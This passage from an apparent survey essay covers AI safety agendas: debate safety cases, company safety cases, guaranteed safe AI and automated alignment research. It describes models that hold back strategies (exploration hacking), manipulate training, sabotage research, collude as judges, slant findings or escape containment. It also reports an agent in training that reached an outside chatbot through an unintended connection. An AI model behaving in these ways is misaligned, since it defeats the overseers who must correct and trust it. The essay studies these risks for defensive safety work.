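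Samuel Arnesen and colleagues (2024) came closer to what the safety case needs, because they trained models to win debates instead of only asking them to argue. The judge, also a language model, became more accurate as the debaters improved. Training an adviser to be persuasive without an opponent did not make the judge more accurate.

Results were weaker when the judge had access to the same information as the debaters. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weak models judge stronger ones on tasks that included mathematics and programming, debate did better than a single adviser but not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. In two earlier studies by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, short debates did not help people answer difficult reading questions.

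The weaker results are more relevant to systems beyond human ability. A debater can often settle a question for a judge who hasn't read a passage by quoting a sentence from it, but a quotation may not help a judge who lacks the skill to follow the argument. However, Buhl and colleagues note that most experiments used simple protocols that hardly broke questions down. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether the more elaborate protocol works, and the good results shouldn't be taken as support for it.

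### The setting of the debate safety case

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues concerns a slightly superhuman AI system that does AI research inside a company. The main danger is that the system sabotages the research, for example by faking results. One copy of the system answers developers' questions but can't run code. Another copy works in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a research question, works for perhaps 12 hours on what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

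Before anyone uses the paper, a version of the model trained as a checker debates whether the paper contains false claims. The developers repeat this debate several times and accept the paper only if it passes every time. Repetition helps against random mistakes, but the checker could miss the same well-hidden flaw in every debate.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. This simplifies the argument, but a system can still mislead people with true statements by choosing what to emphasise. To reduce this risk, they suggest debating the steps of the research as well as the resulting paper. They leave open how much honest answers contribute to alignment more generally.

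### Claim 1: the system has become good at debate

The developer has to show that training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies. That requires a proof that good strategies exist that use a realistic amount of computation, and evidence that further training brings little improvement. It also requires evidence that training didn't stop at a mediocre strategy that small changes couldn't improve.

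The last requirement is the hardest. Buhl and colleagues offer only weak support for it, by noting that algorithms can quickly solve simpler games whose strategies all fit in a table. Debate is far too complicated for that. One defeater is that a model may know something by intuition but need an enormous argument to justify it step by step. Another is gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training. Buhl and colleagues set gradient hacking aside because they assume the system is only slightly superhuman.

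Their main concern is exploration hacking, in which a debater holds back strong arguments so that training never reinforces them. The developer would see training level off and wrongly conclude that the debaters had reached their best play.

The exploration guarantee that Buhl and colleagues require would have to show that the models are not missing substantial rewards in this way. In one proposed test, developers keep Alice unchanged and train Bob further to beat her. If her reward barely falls, she probably wasn't holding back. But both debaters come from the same model, so Bob might be holding back too, in which case Alice's reward could barely fall even if she were holding back. Another test uses the best of many answers from a trusted model to estimate how much reward further exploration should bring.

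They also suggest deliberately creating models that hold back, to learn which techniques expose them. They expect a solution to need new ways of reading a model's internal activity. They are optimistic because measuring missed rewards is a clearer problem than defining and detecting deceptive intentions, but they call the lack of a guarantee a major gap.

### Claim 2: being good at debate means being mostly honest

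The developer can't check this claim by grading the system's answers, because debate is meant for questions that people can't grade. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure, M, that would explore every possible argument and counterargument and ask a judge about every endpoint. M would be infeasible to run. The developer needs a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and good reasons to think that M's answers are true.

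Obfuscated arguments threaten the first part, since M would expose the hidden mistake and a real debate might not. The second part has several defeaters:

- People know some truths only from experience. A good researcher may sense which experiment is promising without being able to prove it, so debate might be useless for some questions.
- A debater might use one word in different senses in different branches of an argument. A judge who sees a single endpoint would not notice. Cross-examination can catch this by punishing inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate lacks this check.
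- Judges may share a bias. Random mistakes should average out over training, but a systematic mistake would teach the debaters to exploit it.
- The AI model that imitates human judges may misrepresent them, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.
- The answers may not be stable. The authors had no evidence to offer on this point and left its place in the diagram empty.

Researchers can test human judges on mathematics, where they know the right answers, but good judgement there may not carry over to other subjects. The developer might argue that the AI judge isn't capable of such deception, but this gets harder to argue as judges improve. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. They suggest giving judges better tools and letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased.

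Instability is less dangerous than the other problems, because the system gives no answer instead of a false one. But frequent refusals could lead a company to switch to a less careful system.

### Claim 3: honesty lasts through deployment

A system that was honest in training may behave differently once it is doing real work, so the plan continues training throughout deployment. Debates still assess the system's answers and actions, and developers regularly retrain it with the same rewards. This part of the plan requires mostly practical evidence, for example that retraining happens often enough and reaches every copy of the model.

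This is the easiest of the four claims to support, but only if the first two are true. Further training with a biased judge would preserve the bias. Further training also corrects mistakes only after they happen, so the claim fails wherever one mistake could be disastrous.

### Claim 4: the setting tolerates some errors

Even if the debaters' error rate stays below a limit ε, the developer still has to show that the remaining errors can't add up to a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that the system would use every error to do as much harm as possible. They name three dangers (false research, malicious code and the system's escape from the data centre) but work out only the first in detail.

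The argument compares the number of bad actions needed for sabotage with the number the system could take in one run. As a made-up example, suppose a run has 1,000 actions, ε is 1% and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. The system would take ten bad actions per run on average. If errors occurred independently, the chance of 30 or more would be about 1 in 5 million. But if they were clustered, with every action bad in one run out of 100, the average error rate would be the same and the chance of sabotage would be 1 in 100. The limit on errors therefore has to hold within each run, not just on average across runs.

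Buhl and colleagues list further defeaters. Continued training might make the system capable enough to do harm in fewer actions. The system might also spread subtle sabotage over many papers. Resetting the data centre is supposed to prevent this, but the system could interfere with the reset, or separate runs could act alike without communicating because they share the same underlying model. Staff might also fail to follow the procedure.

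For a deployment with T decisions, they summarise the possible loss, compared with a fully aligned system, as a quantity that grows no faster than:

ρk√T + ρε′T

Here ρ is the most harm that one decision can do, k is the delay before retraining, and ε′ is the error rate that remains even when the debaters play well. The first term comes from correcting mistakes late, and it shrinks per decision as the deployment goes on. The second stays at ρε′ per decision, so longer training during deployment can't make up for a flawed game. If ρ is very large, neither term is reassuring. The authors accept that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be in a low-stakes setting, and they offer only early ideas for extending the argument to them.

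### The weakest claim and the failures that spread

Claim 1 was the weakest when Buhl and colleagues wrote, because it depends on an exploration guarantee that nobody knew how to obtain. Claim 2 can fail in more ways, though, and some would be harder to notice. If judges share a bias, for example, training could look successful by every measure the developer has.

Several failures would also undermine more than one claim:

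| Failure | Claims affected | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model holds back strategies | 1, 3 and 4 | Initial training, later training and the checker all rely on the model exploring properly |
| Judges share a bias | 2, 3 and 4 | The same bias rewards false answers, preserves them and lets a false paper pass |
| The AI judge misrepresents people | 2, 3 and 4 | All the debates use its decisions |
| Capabilities jump | 1, 2 and 4 | The model might manipulate training, the judge might learn to deceive, and sabotage might take fewer actions |

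Because of these connections, multiplying four separate estimates would underestimate the chance that all four claims hold. The connections also mean that the checker is not an independent backup. A developer who wants one would have to add something that doesn't rely on debate, such as tests that give the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. Dung and Mai suggested representation engineering for a similar reason.

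The diagram has places for 15 pieces of evidence, two of them empty. It covers only the system in the data centre and one of the three dangers. If all 15 pieces were necessary and independent, 95% confidence in the conclusion would require about 99.7% confidence in each. Few could reach that level with current methods. Proofs might reach it, but the evidence about human judgement and possible sabotage depends on experiments and expert opinion. The research is still worthwhile because the diagram shows which results would help most. Work on exploration hacking should come first.

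### How far companies use safety cases

By 2025 Google DeepMind had committed to producing safety cases for future systems that reach certain capability levels, and Anthropic and OpenAI had promised similar documents. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025) quotes a promise to write an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them.

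Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has much of the form of a safety case. Its argument about misalignment has eight numbered claims, and Anthropic gives likelihoods in words instead of numbers. One claim is that severe, widespread and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the models in question and an assessment of their alignment. Anthropic uses only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" in each sub-claim.

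The conclusion can be stronger than its parts because these are separate lines of evidence for the same point, a structure Barrett and colleagues thought might help. How much stronger depends on whether those lines share a weakness. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. That could make both the earlier and the current models look better than they are.

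OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further in linking such documents to training. It proposes requiring structured safety documents before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. Feakins and colleagues had criticised AI developers for writing safety cases only after development, so requiring the documents earlier is an improvement by their standard.

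The guidelines also include a version of the search for defeaters. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague outside the training team writes a dissenting report on each case, and the team has to respond. Several senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can stop the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alarm in time. OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice when it published the guidelines.

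A dissenting report is useful only if its writer feels free to be critical. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI accused the three of breaking its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute, and denied firing them for raising safety concerns.

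In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company protects models from training to public release, with a safety review before each new stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. At that stage the company depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. Alignment matters more once staff use a model outside its isolated environment, where the model can reach the internet and the company's own code. OpenAI then needs some of the evidence that the debate safety case is meant to provide, but for now it relies on behavioural tests and monitoring instead.

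An incident on 20 September provides real figures for a chain much like the one Barrett and colleagues analysed. An AI agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the work took another two and a half hours. Most of the delay therefore came from stopping the system, whereas detection was the weakest step in the made-up example. OpenAI has since built a central control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A safety case that used this figure would also need evidence of how long people take to give the order.

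## Guaranteed safe AI: a world model, a specification and a verifier

Much of the evidence in the debate safety case would have to come from experiments, which rarely justify very high confidence. Guaranteed safe AI is a family of plans that rely on mathematical guarantees instead. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines it by three components. A world model describes the effects of an AI system's actions, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or puts a limit on the probability that it won't.

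The AI system can't act until the verifier approves, so nobody has to understand its inner workings or trust its motives. Debate, by contrast, depends on training that makes the debaters honest. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI testing to early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought failures below 0.4% per decade.

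### What the guarantee covers

For each state of the world and each action, the world model m gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A single distribution can express a known risk, such as a 2% chance that a pump fails, while a set can also express uncertainty about the risk itself, such as a chance between 1% and 5%. The system then has to be safe across the whole range.

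The specification ψ gives a number between 0 and 1 for the system's policy π, which is its rule for choosing actions. The number might be the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier calculates or estimates ψ(π, m), where m is the world model, and operators use the system only if the result is acceptable.

The guarantee therefore describes the model, and it holds in the real world only as far as the model does. Suppose the verifier proves that a system is safe for n steps, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. The chance that the system is safe in reality is then at least:

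(1 − ε)ⁿ

The plan therefore works only if all three components work. A flawless proof does not guarantee safety if the model is wrong or the specification leaves out something important. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that the landing software had no internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the physical landing or faults in the electronics. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

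### The levels of each component

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the methods for building each component by how much safety each method would provide if it worked. Readiness levels instead measure how close a technology is to working.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
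| 2 | A learned source of causal models, tested against human theories | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks supplying some concepts | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
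| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts written by AI and all audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
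| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. For a narrow job, the lowest levels worth relying on are probably 8 for the verifier and 3 for both the world model and the specification. Below level 3, a black-box AI interprets the specification, so a proof would cover only that AI's understanding of the words. A learned world model at level 2 might also be wrong where people have no theory to test it against.

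Level 3 specifications cover only limited properties, so a general-purpose system would need a specification at level 5 or 6. Averaging the levels of the world model, specification and verifier would hide a weak component.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set a slightly lower standard when it began funding this work. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) aimed for verifiers at levels 7 to 9. Level 7 allows estimates that are certain to become correct only with unlimited computing time.

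### A battery on a power grid

Balancing an electricity grid was one of the demonstrations that Dalrymple proposed. Suppose an AI system controls a large battery on a grid that should run at 50 hertz. The frequency falls when customers use more power than the generators supply, and rises when they use less. The AI decides every second how much power the battery should supply or absorb. With made-up numbers, a very simple world model is:

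next x = x + 0.1(u + w)

Here x is the difference between the grid's frequency and 50 hertz. The battery's output is u and the surplus from the rest of the grid is w, both in hundreds of megawatts. A negative w is a shortage. The model restricts w to values between −1 and 1 but doesn't predict it.

The specification is that x must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. The verifier approves an action only if:

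|x + 0.1u| ≤ 0.4

The worst w then changes the frequency by another 0.1 hertz, so x stays within 0.5. A battery that can supply or absorb 100 megawatts always has an acceptable action, because it can move the frequency 0.1 hertz back towards 50. If the AI proposes an unacceptable action, a simple backup controller takes over. A grid that starts within the limits therefore stays within them forever, however clever or badly motivated the AI is.

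People can check this proof in a minute, so it would be at level 10. The grid could still fail in several ways:

- The battery runs flat, which the model doesn't allow for, and the backup controller has nothing left to use.
- A power station breaks down and removes 300 megawatts at once. Then w is −3, and x could fall to −0.7.
- Engineers later let the AI disconnect customers, and it keeps the frequency steady by cutting off a hospital. The specification mentions only frequency.

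The proof is correct in all of these cases. Engineers could add the battery's charge to the model and a rule about disconnections to the specification. Ammann's 2026 revision of *Safeguarded AI* suggests specifications that limit the probability of harm compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

Rare disturbances still matter over long periods. If the chance that w goes outside its limits is at most one in a million each second, the guarantee is at least 92% for a day but practically zero for a year. A 97% guarantee for a year would require a chance of about one in a billion each second. Engineers can add a monitor that compares the grid with the model and switches to the backup when the two differ, but this works only if the backup has time to react.

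A real grid has far more variables, and its controller might be a neural network. Nora Ammann, who took over ARIA's programme from Dalrymple, warns that a direct proof may then be impractical. Researchers could instead train a neural certificate, a mathematical function whose existence implies that the system is safe. Finding the function is hard, but checking it takes much less computation.

### Whether a rough model is enough

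Dickson argued that researchers will get proofs only about rough approximations of the physical world, and only for short periods. He also pointed out that a precise model needs detailed data about its starting conditions, and collecting that data is often the most expensive part of the work.

Ammann answered him in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agreed that no model is perfect, but said that a model can be accurate without being exact. A prediction that a machine will stay below 50 degrees can be right without giving the exact temperature. The limit on w in the battery example is the same kind of claim. Formal-methods researchers call a model that works this way a sound overapproximation, because it includes everything that could happen and usually some things that couldn't. It doesn't need exact starting conditions if it covers all the plausible ones.

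Ammann also defended guarantees that cover only a short time. An advanced controller can be safe to use if the verifier shows, every few moments, that a simpler controller could still bring the system back to safety.

These replies work for the battery, but a cautious model can make a system useless. If w could be anywhere between −6 and 6, the worst disturbance would move the frequency by 0.6 hertz. No action could then guarantee staying within 0.5 hertz, so the verifier would reject them all. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thought it absurd to expect overapproximations that are both sound and useful. That seems too pessimistic for a grid or an aircraft, where engineers can measure the disturbances, but it is a serious objection in more complicated settings.

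Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring is how engineers find out that the model is no longer accurate. This is why the same commenter was wrong to think that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless.

### Why a general-purpose system is harder

If a company wants a guarantee that its chatbot never gives harmful advice, the world model has to describe what people will do with the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build an understandable and highly accurate model of human behaviour, so they suggest modelling a set of possible behaviours instead. If that set contains everything a reader might do, almost any useful answer could lead to harm, so the verifier would reject it. If the set is smaller, somebody has to justify what it leaves out. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe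 AI* asked Ammann how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology.

The specification needs a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues offer one as a starting point, in which an action causes harm if its outcome is worse than a default and another action would have led to a better outcome. Whether an action counts as harm therefore depends on the default, and there is no mathematical way to decide which default is right. Suppose an AI recommends a drug that extends a patient's life by two years, when another drug would have extended it by three. This is harm if the default is three extra years, but not if the default is the few months the patient would have had without treatment.

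A developer could instead forbid advice that the AI believes is harmful. The plan would then need a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs, which is another unproven component.

The range of possible side effects also grows. A commenter on Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* wrote that programmers can prove that software never runs two motors in opposite directions. Proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's server is much harder, because the specification would have to describe every way the rest of the world could break.

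Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This is only partly convincing, because the AI's knowledge might be in a form that people can't audit, leaving them with only a level 1 model. An attacker also needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful one. Their stronger argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

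Some researchers look for theoretical limits on AI safety. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that safety, trust and human-level generality are incompatible under strict definitions, in which a safe system never makes a false claim. The result doesn't rule out a system with a small, known probability of failure, which is what most plans for guaranteed safe AI aim for. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports that even simple forms of the problem of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. Steve Omohundro, who helped develop guaranteed safe AI, had already answered a similar objection in the discussion of Dickson's essay. He wrote that engineers can design their programs to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify every possible program.

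Critics and supporters sometimes have different claims in mind. Dickson objected that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a virus in a human body for years, whereas in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Another reader replied that a machine could be made unable to produce certain known pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues propose such a machine, which needs a list of pathogens and a reliable way to match sequences against it. But they also propose an AI bioengineer that limits the risk from any sequence, and Dickson's objection to that is strong. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that such plans require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

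### Proofs have advanced faster than models

AI systems have become much better at proving things. Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (May 2026) described how an internal OpenAI model had solved a geometry problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In October, Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* covered an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. OpenAI also released a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks every step, so readers don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. Omohundro had reported that several experts expected AI to reach PhD level at theorem proving by 2026, and they were right.

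Proofs about large software systems are still laborious, because the effort has historically grown quickly with the size of the system. Ammann says AI agents now write software much faster than anyone can verify it. But her programme expects AI to reduce the effort of verification, and the progress in mathematics makes this plausible.

World models and specifications have not kept pace. An AI can check a proof immediately with a proof checker, but it can test a world model only against data, which may be slow to collect and may not include the rare events that matter most. No program can check whether a specification captures what people want. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, people have to place more of their trust in the specifications and assumptions, so these need the most careful review.

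Experts can already write good models and specifications for some narrow systems, such as aircraft controllers. For chatbots, developers mostly rely on human ratings and on principles in ordinary language that another AI interprets, which are specifications at levels 1 and 2. In Ammann's plan, a common language for modelling physical systems, software and uncertainty together is still a research goal. Even a narrow model can take a lot of human work. One ARIA team interviewed more than 80 people in the drug industry while building models of its supply chains.

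The next table shows how a better verifier changes the agenda's odds of success. The figures are made up, and each is conditional on the components to its left working.

| Application | World model | Specification | Verifier | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, with a weak verifier | 80% | 80% | 40% | 26% |
| Narrow, with a strong verifier | 80% | 80% | 95% | 61% |
| General, with a weak verifier | 10% | 10% | 40% | 0.4% |
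| General, with a strong verifier | 10% | 10% | 95% | 1% |

The better verifier multiplies both plans' chances of success by about 2.4. The narrow plan becomes more likely than not to succeed, but the general plan still almost certainly fails, and even a perfect verifier would leave its chance at 1%. Raising the general plan's other two components to 30% each would bring its chance to about 9%.

AI may help to do that. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to write models as readable programs, criticise specifications and find cases where two specifications disagree. Dickson doubted that AI would help much with modelling until it became superintelligent, which he thought would be too late. He argued that human experts had already spent millions of hours on these problems, so adding AI systems of the same ability might not change much. The recent progress in mathematics weakens that argument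 wherever researchers can test ideas easily. The argument is stronger where progress depends on measurements. Google's researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and faster reasoning alone wouldn't have collected the data.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA gave its Safeguarded AI programme a budget of £59 million. The programme started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple's original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check an autonomous agent's actions against a world model and a specification. The work had three parts:

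- Tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs.
- Machine learning, to adapt leading AI models to build world models and find proofs, and to train controllers that a verifier could check.
- Applications, with a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as electricity grids or clinical trials.

Dalrymple hoped to build a scientific consensus that people could keep powerful AI behind such safeguards, become acceptably safe from rogue AI within 15 years, and get more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. He thought competitors might then agree to take this approach. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine teams would work on the applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

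That November, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part just before applications for its main award closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading models had improved faster than he expected and many of the abilities he had planned to fund would probably arrive anyway. He thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have chosen no team. The £18 million went to the tools instead.

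In 2026, ARIA made cybersecurity the priority and dropped a planned second round for physical systems, although the existing projects could finish. Its *Safeguarded AI* page now lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. Ammann says the direction also changed because a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

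This was a sensible response to the uneven progress. A program's behaviour is much easier to describe exactly than a patient's, so a strong verifier helps most with software. But ARIA will learn less about the weaker components. Eight successful cybersecurity projects would be little evidence that anyone can build a trustworthy model of a hospital, and even less that anyone can build one of society.

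### The value of partial success

Dalrymple and colleagues list smaller products that would be useful even without a general solution, including computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in permitted places, and remote off-switches. HACMS, a project by the US defence research agency DARPA, is a good precedent. Its engineers built formally verified software into real vehicles, including a helicopter, and the verified parts withstood sustained attacks by expert testers.

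Even a narrow proof has to apply to the machine actually in use. Dickson asked how a buyer would know that the device on their desk matches the one in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing faults. The user of a chatbot on a distant server has no simple way to tell. He concluded that such guarantees would need continual physical inspections. In the 2026 plan, Ammann acknowledges that this is an open problem and suggests borrowing methods from cryptography and supply-chain security. The problem is easier to solve for a company checking software on its own computers.

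Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety. That is fair, since a verified firewall doesn't make an AI system pursue the right goals. Verification could still strengthen the containment in a plan such as Google DeepMind's by proving that the limits on what a model can reach will hold.

However, the proof would cover only the routes the specification describes. The OpenAI agent that reached an outside chatbot in September went through a connection its developers had not meant it to use. A company that verifies its containment should therefore also pay people to look for ways out that the specification omits.

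## Handing alignment research to AI systems

ARIA dropped the machine-learning part of its programme because it expected ordinary progress in AI to supply many of the abilities it had planned to fund. Other plans rely on AI progress in a similar way, but for alignment research as a whole. Developers would build AI systems that are good enough to do alignment research and safe enough to trust with it, and those systems would work out how to align much more capable ones. People would have to solve only the easier problem of building the first systems.

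### OpenAI's Superalignment programme

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced a team to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. They set a goal of solving the main technical problems in four years. They wrote that RLHF would not be enough for such systems. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then use huge amounts of computing power to scale up its work.

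Leike's reasoning was that nobody had to align a superintelligence in one go. Each system needed only to help align its immediate successor, which he considered a much easier problem. But the first automated researcher had to be trustworthy as well as capable, a point that AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, makes central to the plan. The team therefore set itself three jobs:

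- Train the system on tasks that people find hard to judge, with other AI systems helping to evaluate its work.
- Search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model.
- Train some models to be misaligned on purpose, and confirm that the team's methods catch the worst cases.

The four-year goal also included convincing other researchers that the problem was solved, so the team needed evidence as well as a method.

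OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that allocation. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team about ten months after announcing it.

The programme ended too early to show whether its technical plan could work. Its end showed that the plan also needed a company to keep paying for the work, which was not on the list of research jobs. A forecaster building a reference class of alignment agendas should count this one among the projects that stopped.

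### The plan since then

OpenAI kept the idea after the team disbanded, and now aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, says the company has already reached its earlier goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI expects the automated researcher to work on alignment as well as on making AI more capable, whereas its goal in 2023 was specifically an automated alignment researcher.

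Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) makes a more defensive case for automating safety research, as a way to keep pace now that AI is beginning to help build its successors.

Joe Carlsmith examined the plan in 2025, in an essay and a talk at Anthropic, and thought developers had a real chance of making it work. He thought much depended on whether anyone can evaluate the research. People can evaluate some alignment research by running experiments or checking proofs, but they have more trouble with conceptual research, such as deciding what an honest AI system would be like or whether a test measures the right thing. Carlsmith suggested first automating the research that people can evaluate, doing a great deal of it, and using the results to automate the conceptual part safely. For example, AI systems could run thousands of experiments on which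 oversight methods catch planted errors, and developers could use the best methods to supervise conceptual work.

For the whole plan to succeed, five things have to be true:

- AI systems become good at open-ended research, which includes choosing questions and interpreting results.
- They make an honest effort, without holding back or slanting their findings.
- People, or weaker AI systems that people trust, can tell good results from bad ones.
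- Each generation of AI can oversee the next.
- All of this happens before anyone builds a system too dangerous for the existing safeguards.

Strength in one component can partly make up for weakness in another. If people could check every result perfectly, a dishonest AI system could waste their time but not mislead them. People could rely on a perfectly honest system's reports of its own uncertainty. But neither honesty nor checking would help if the research came too late.

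### How well AI systems do research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measures how much its coding agents contribute. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not explain the whole improvement.

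Whether somebody notices an agent's failures matters more than its success rate. At a 46% success rate, an agent that had to complete five such tasks in a row would succeed about 2% of the time, if the tasks were independent, which would be disastrous for an unsupervised research project. But if each failure is obvious and the agent can try again with the same odds, it needs only about 2.2 attempts per task on average.

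Agents still seem weakest at deciding what to do. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote. Researchers interviewed for the November report complained about agents' research judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The researchers credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said OpenAI's Codex agent had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

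*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to people. The top models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A November update, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any plan in which AI systems grade one another.

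AI systems do much better when progress on an alignment problem can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to reduce, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes, measured the result on public benchmarks and used the scores to improve its method. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks.

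The best agent methods beat the human ones. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the people. The agents' methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents off with human ideas didn't improve their results.

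The experiment shows that the agents can make progress on a fault once somebody has found a good way to measure it. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because they can be measured well, and contrast them with harder problems such as scalable oversight. Eight hours is a short time for a person to develop a training method, so the experiment doesn't show how the agents compare with a team that has months. The extra tests matter because Claude's earlier gains in weak-to-strong training disappeared in production.

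### Whether the effort is honest

A capable model with its own aims might do poor work on research that threatened those aims, or present its findings misleadingly. Developers could easily mistake either for ordinary incompetence, particularly in a field where most ideas fail anyway.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models seemed to him pretty well aligned, but that he was still very worried about future ones. If he is right, developers could probably start by handing alignment research to models that deserve some trust. They would still need to find out when that trust stopped being justified, and good behaviour by earlier models is limited evidence of how a more capable one will behave.

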